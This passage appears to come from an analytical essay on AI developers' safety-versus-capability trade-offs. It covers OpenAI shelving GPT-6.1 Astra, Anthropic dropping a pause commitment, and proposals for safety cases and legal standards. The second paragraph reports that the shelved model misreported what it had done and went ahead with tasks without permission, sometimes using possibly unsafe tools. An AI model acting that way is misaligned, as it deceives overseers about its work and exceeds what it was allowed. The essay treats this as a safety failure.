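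Releases have also slowed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the first delay in August. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

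Neither model was better on both performance and safety, so OpenAI had to choose between them. It applied a fixed safety standard, which the more capable model failed to meet, and didn't accept extra capability as compensation. The case partly supports the view that safety and usefulness are complements, because an agent that misreports its work is less useful than one would expect from its test scores. But OpenAI has not said how much revenue it expected to lose, or whether customers would have avoided the model.

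In the competition model, a company gives up performance when it expects a disaster to do it more harm. The July break-in may have raised OpenAI's estimate of that harm. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that it had made the work more urgent. The earlier promise to pause probably mattered too, since breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation. One company's decisions over a few months are not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

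Other developers may not make the same choice. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios notes that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic was concerned about one developer pausing while others continue. In the invented game, a developer that pauses alone is like the company that stays at 50 while its rival moves to 75, and that company gets the lowest payoff in the table.

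OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that developers and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. OpenAI has since promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards and to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Like the British test, this would put the burden of proof on the organisation creating the risk. OpenAI says it hasn't yet reached its goal of full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

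A legal duty to meet such a standard would change the incentive more than a voluntary promise, because rivals would face the same safety tax. Existing law doesn't impose that duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules, and noted that some internal ones went beyond what the law required. A competitor could leave those practices out and still comply.
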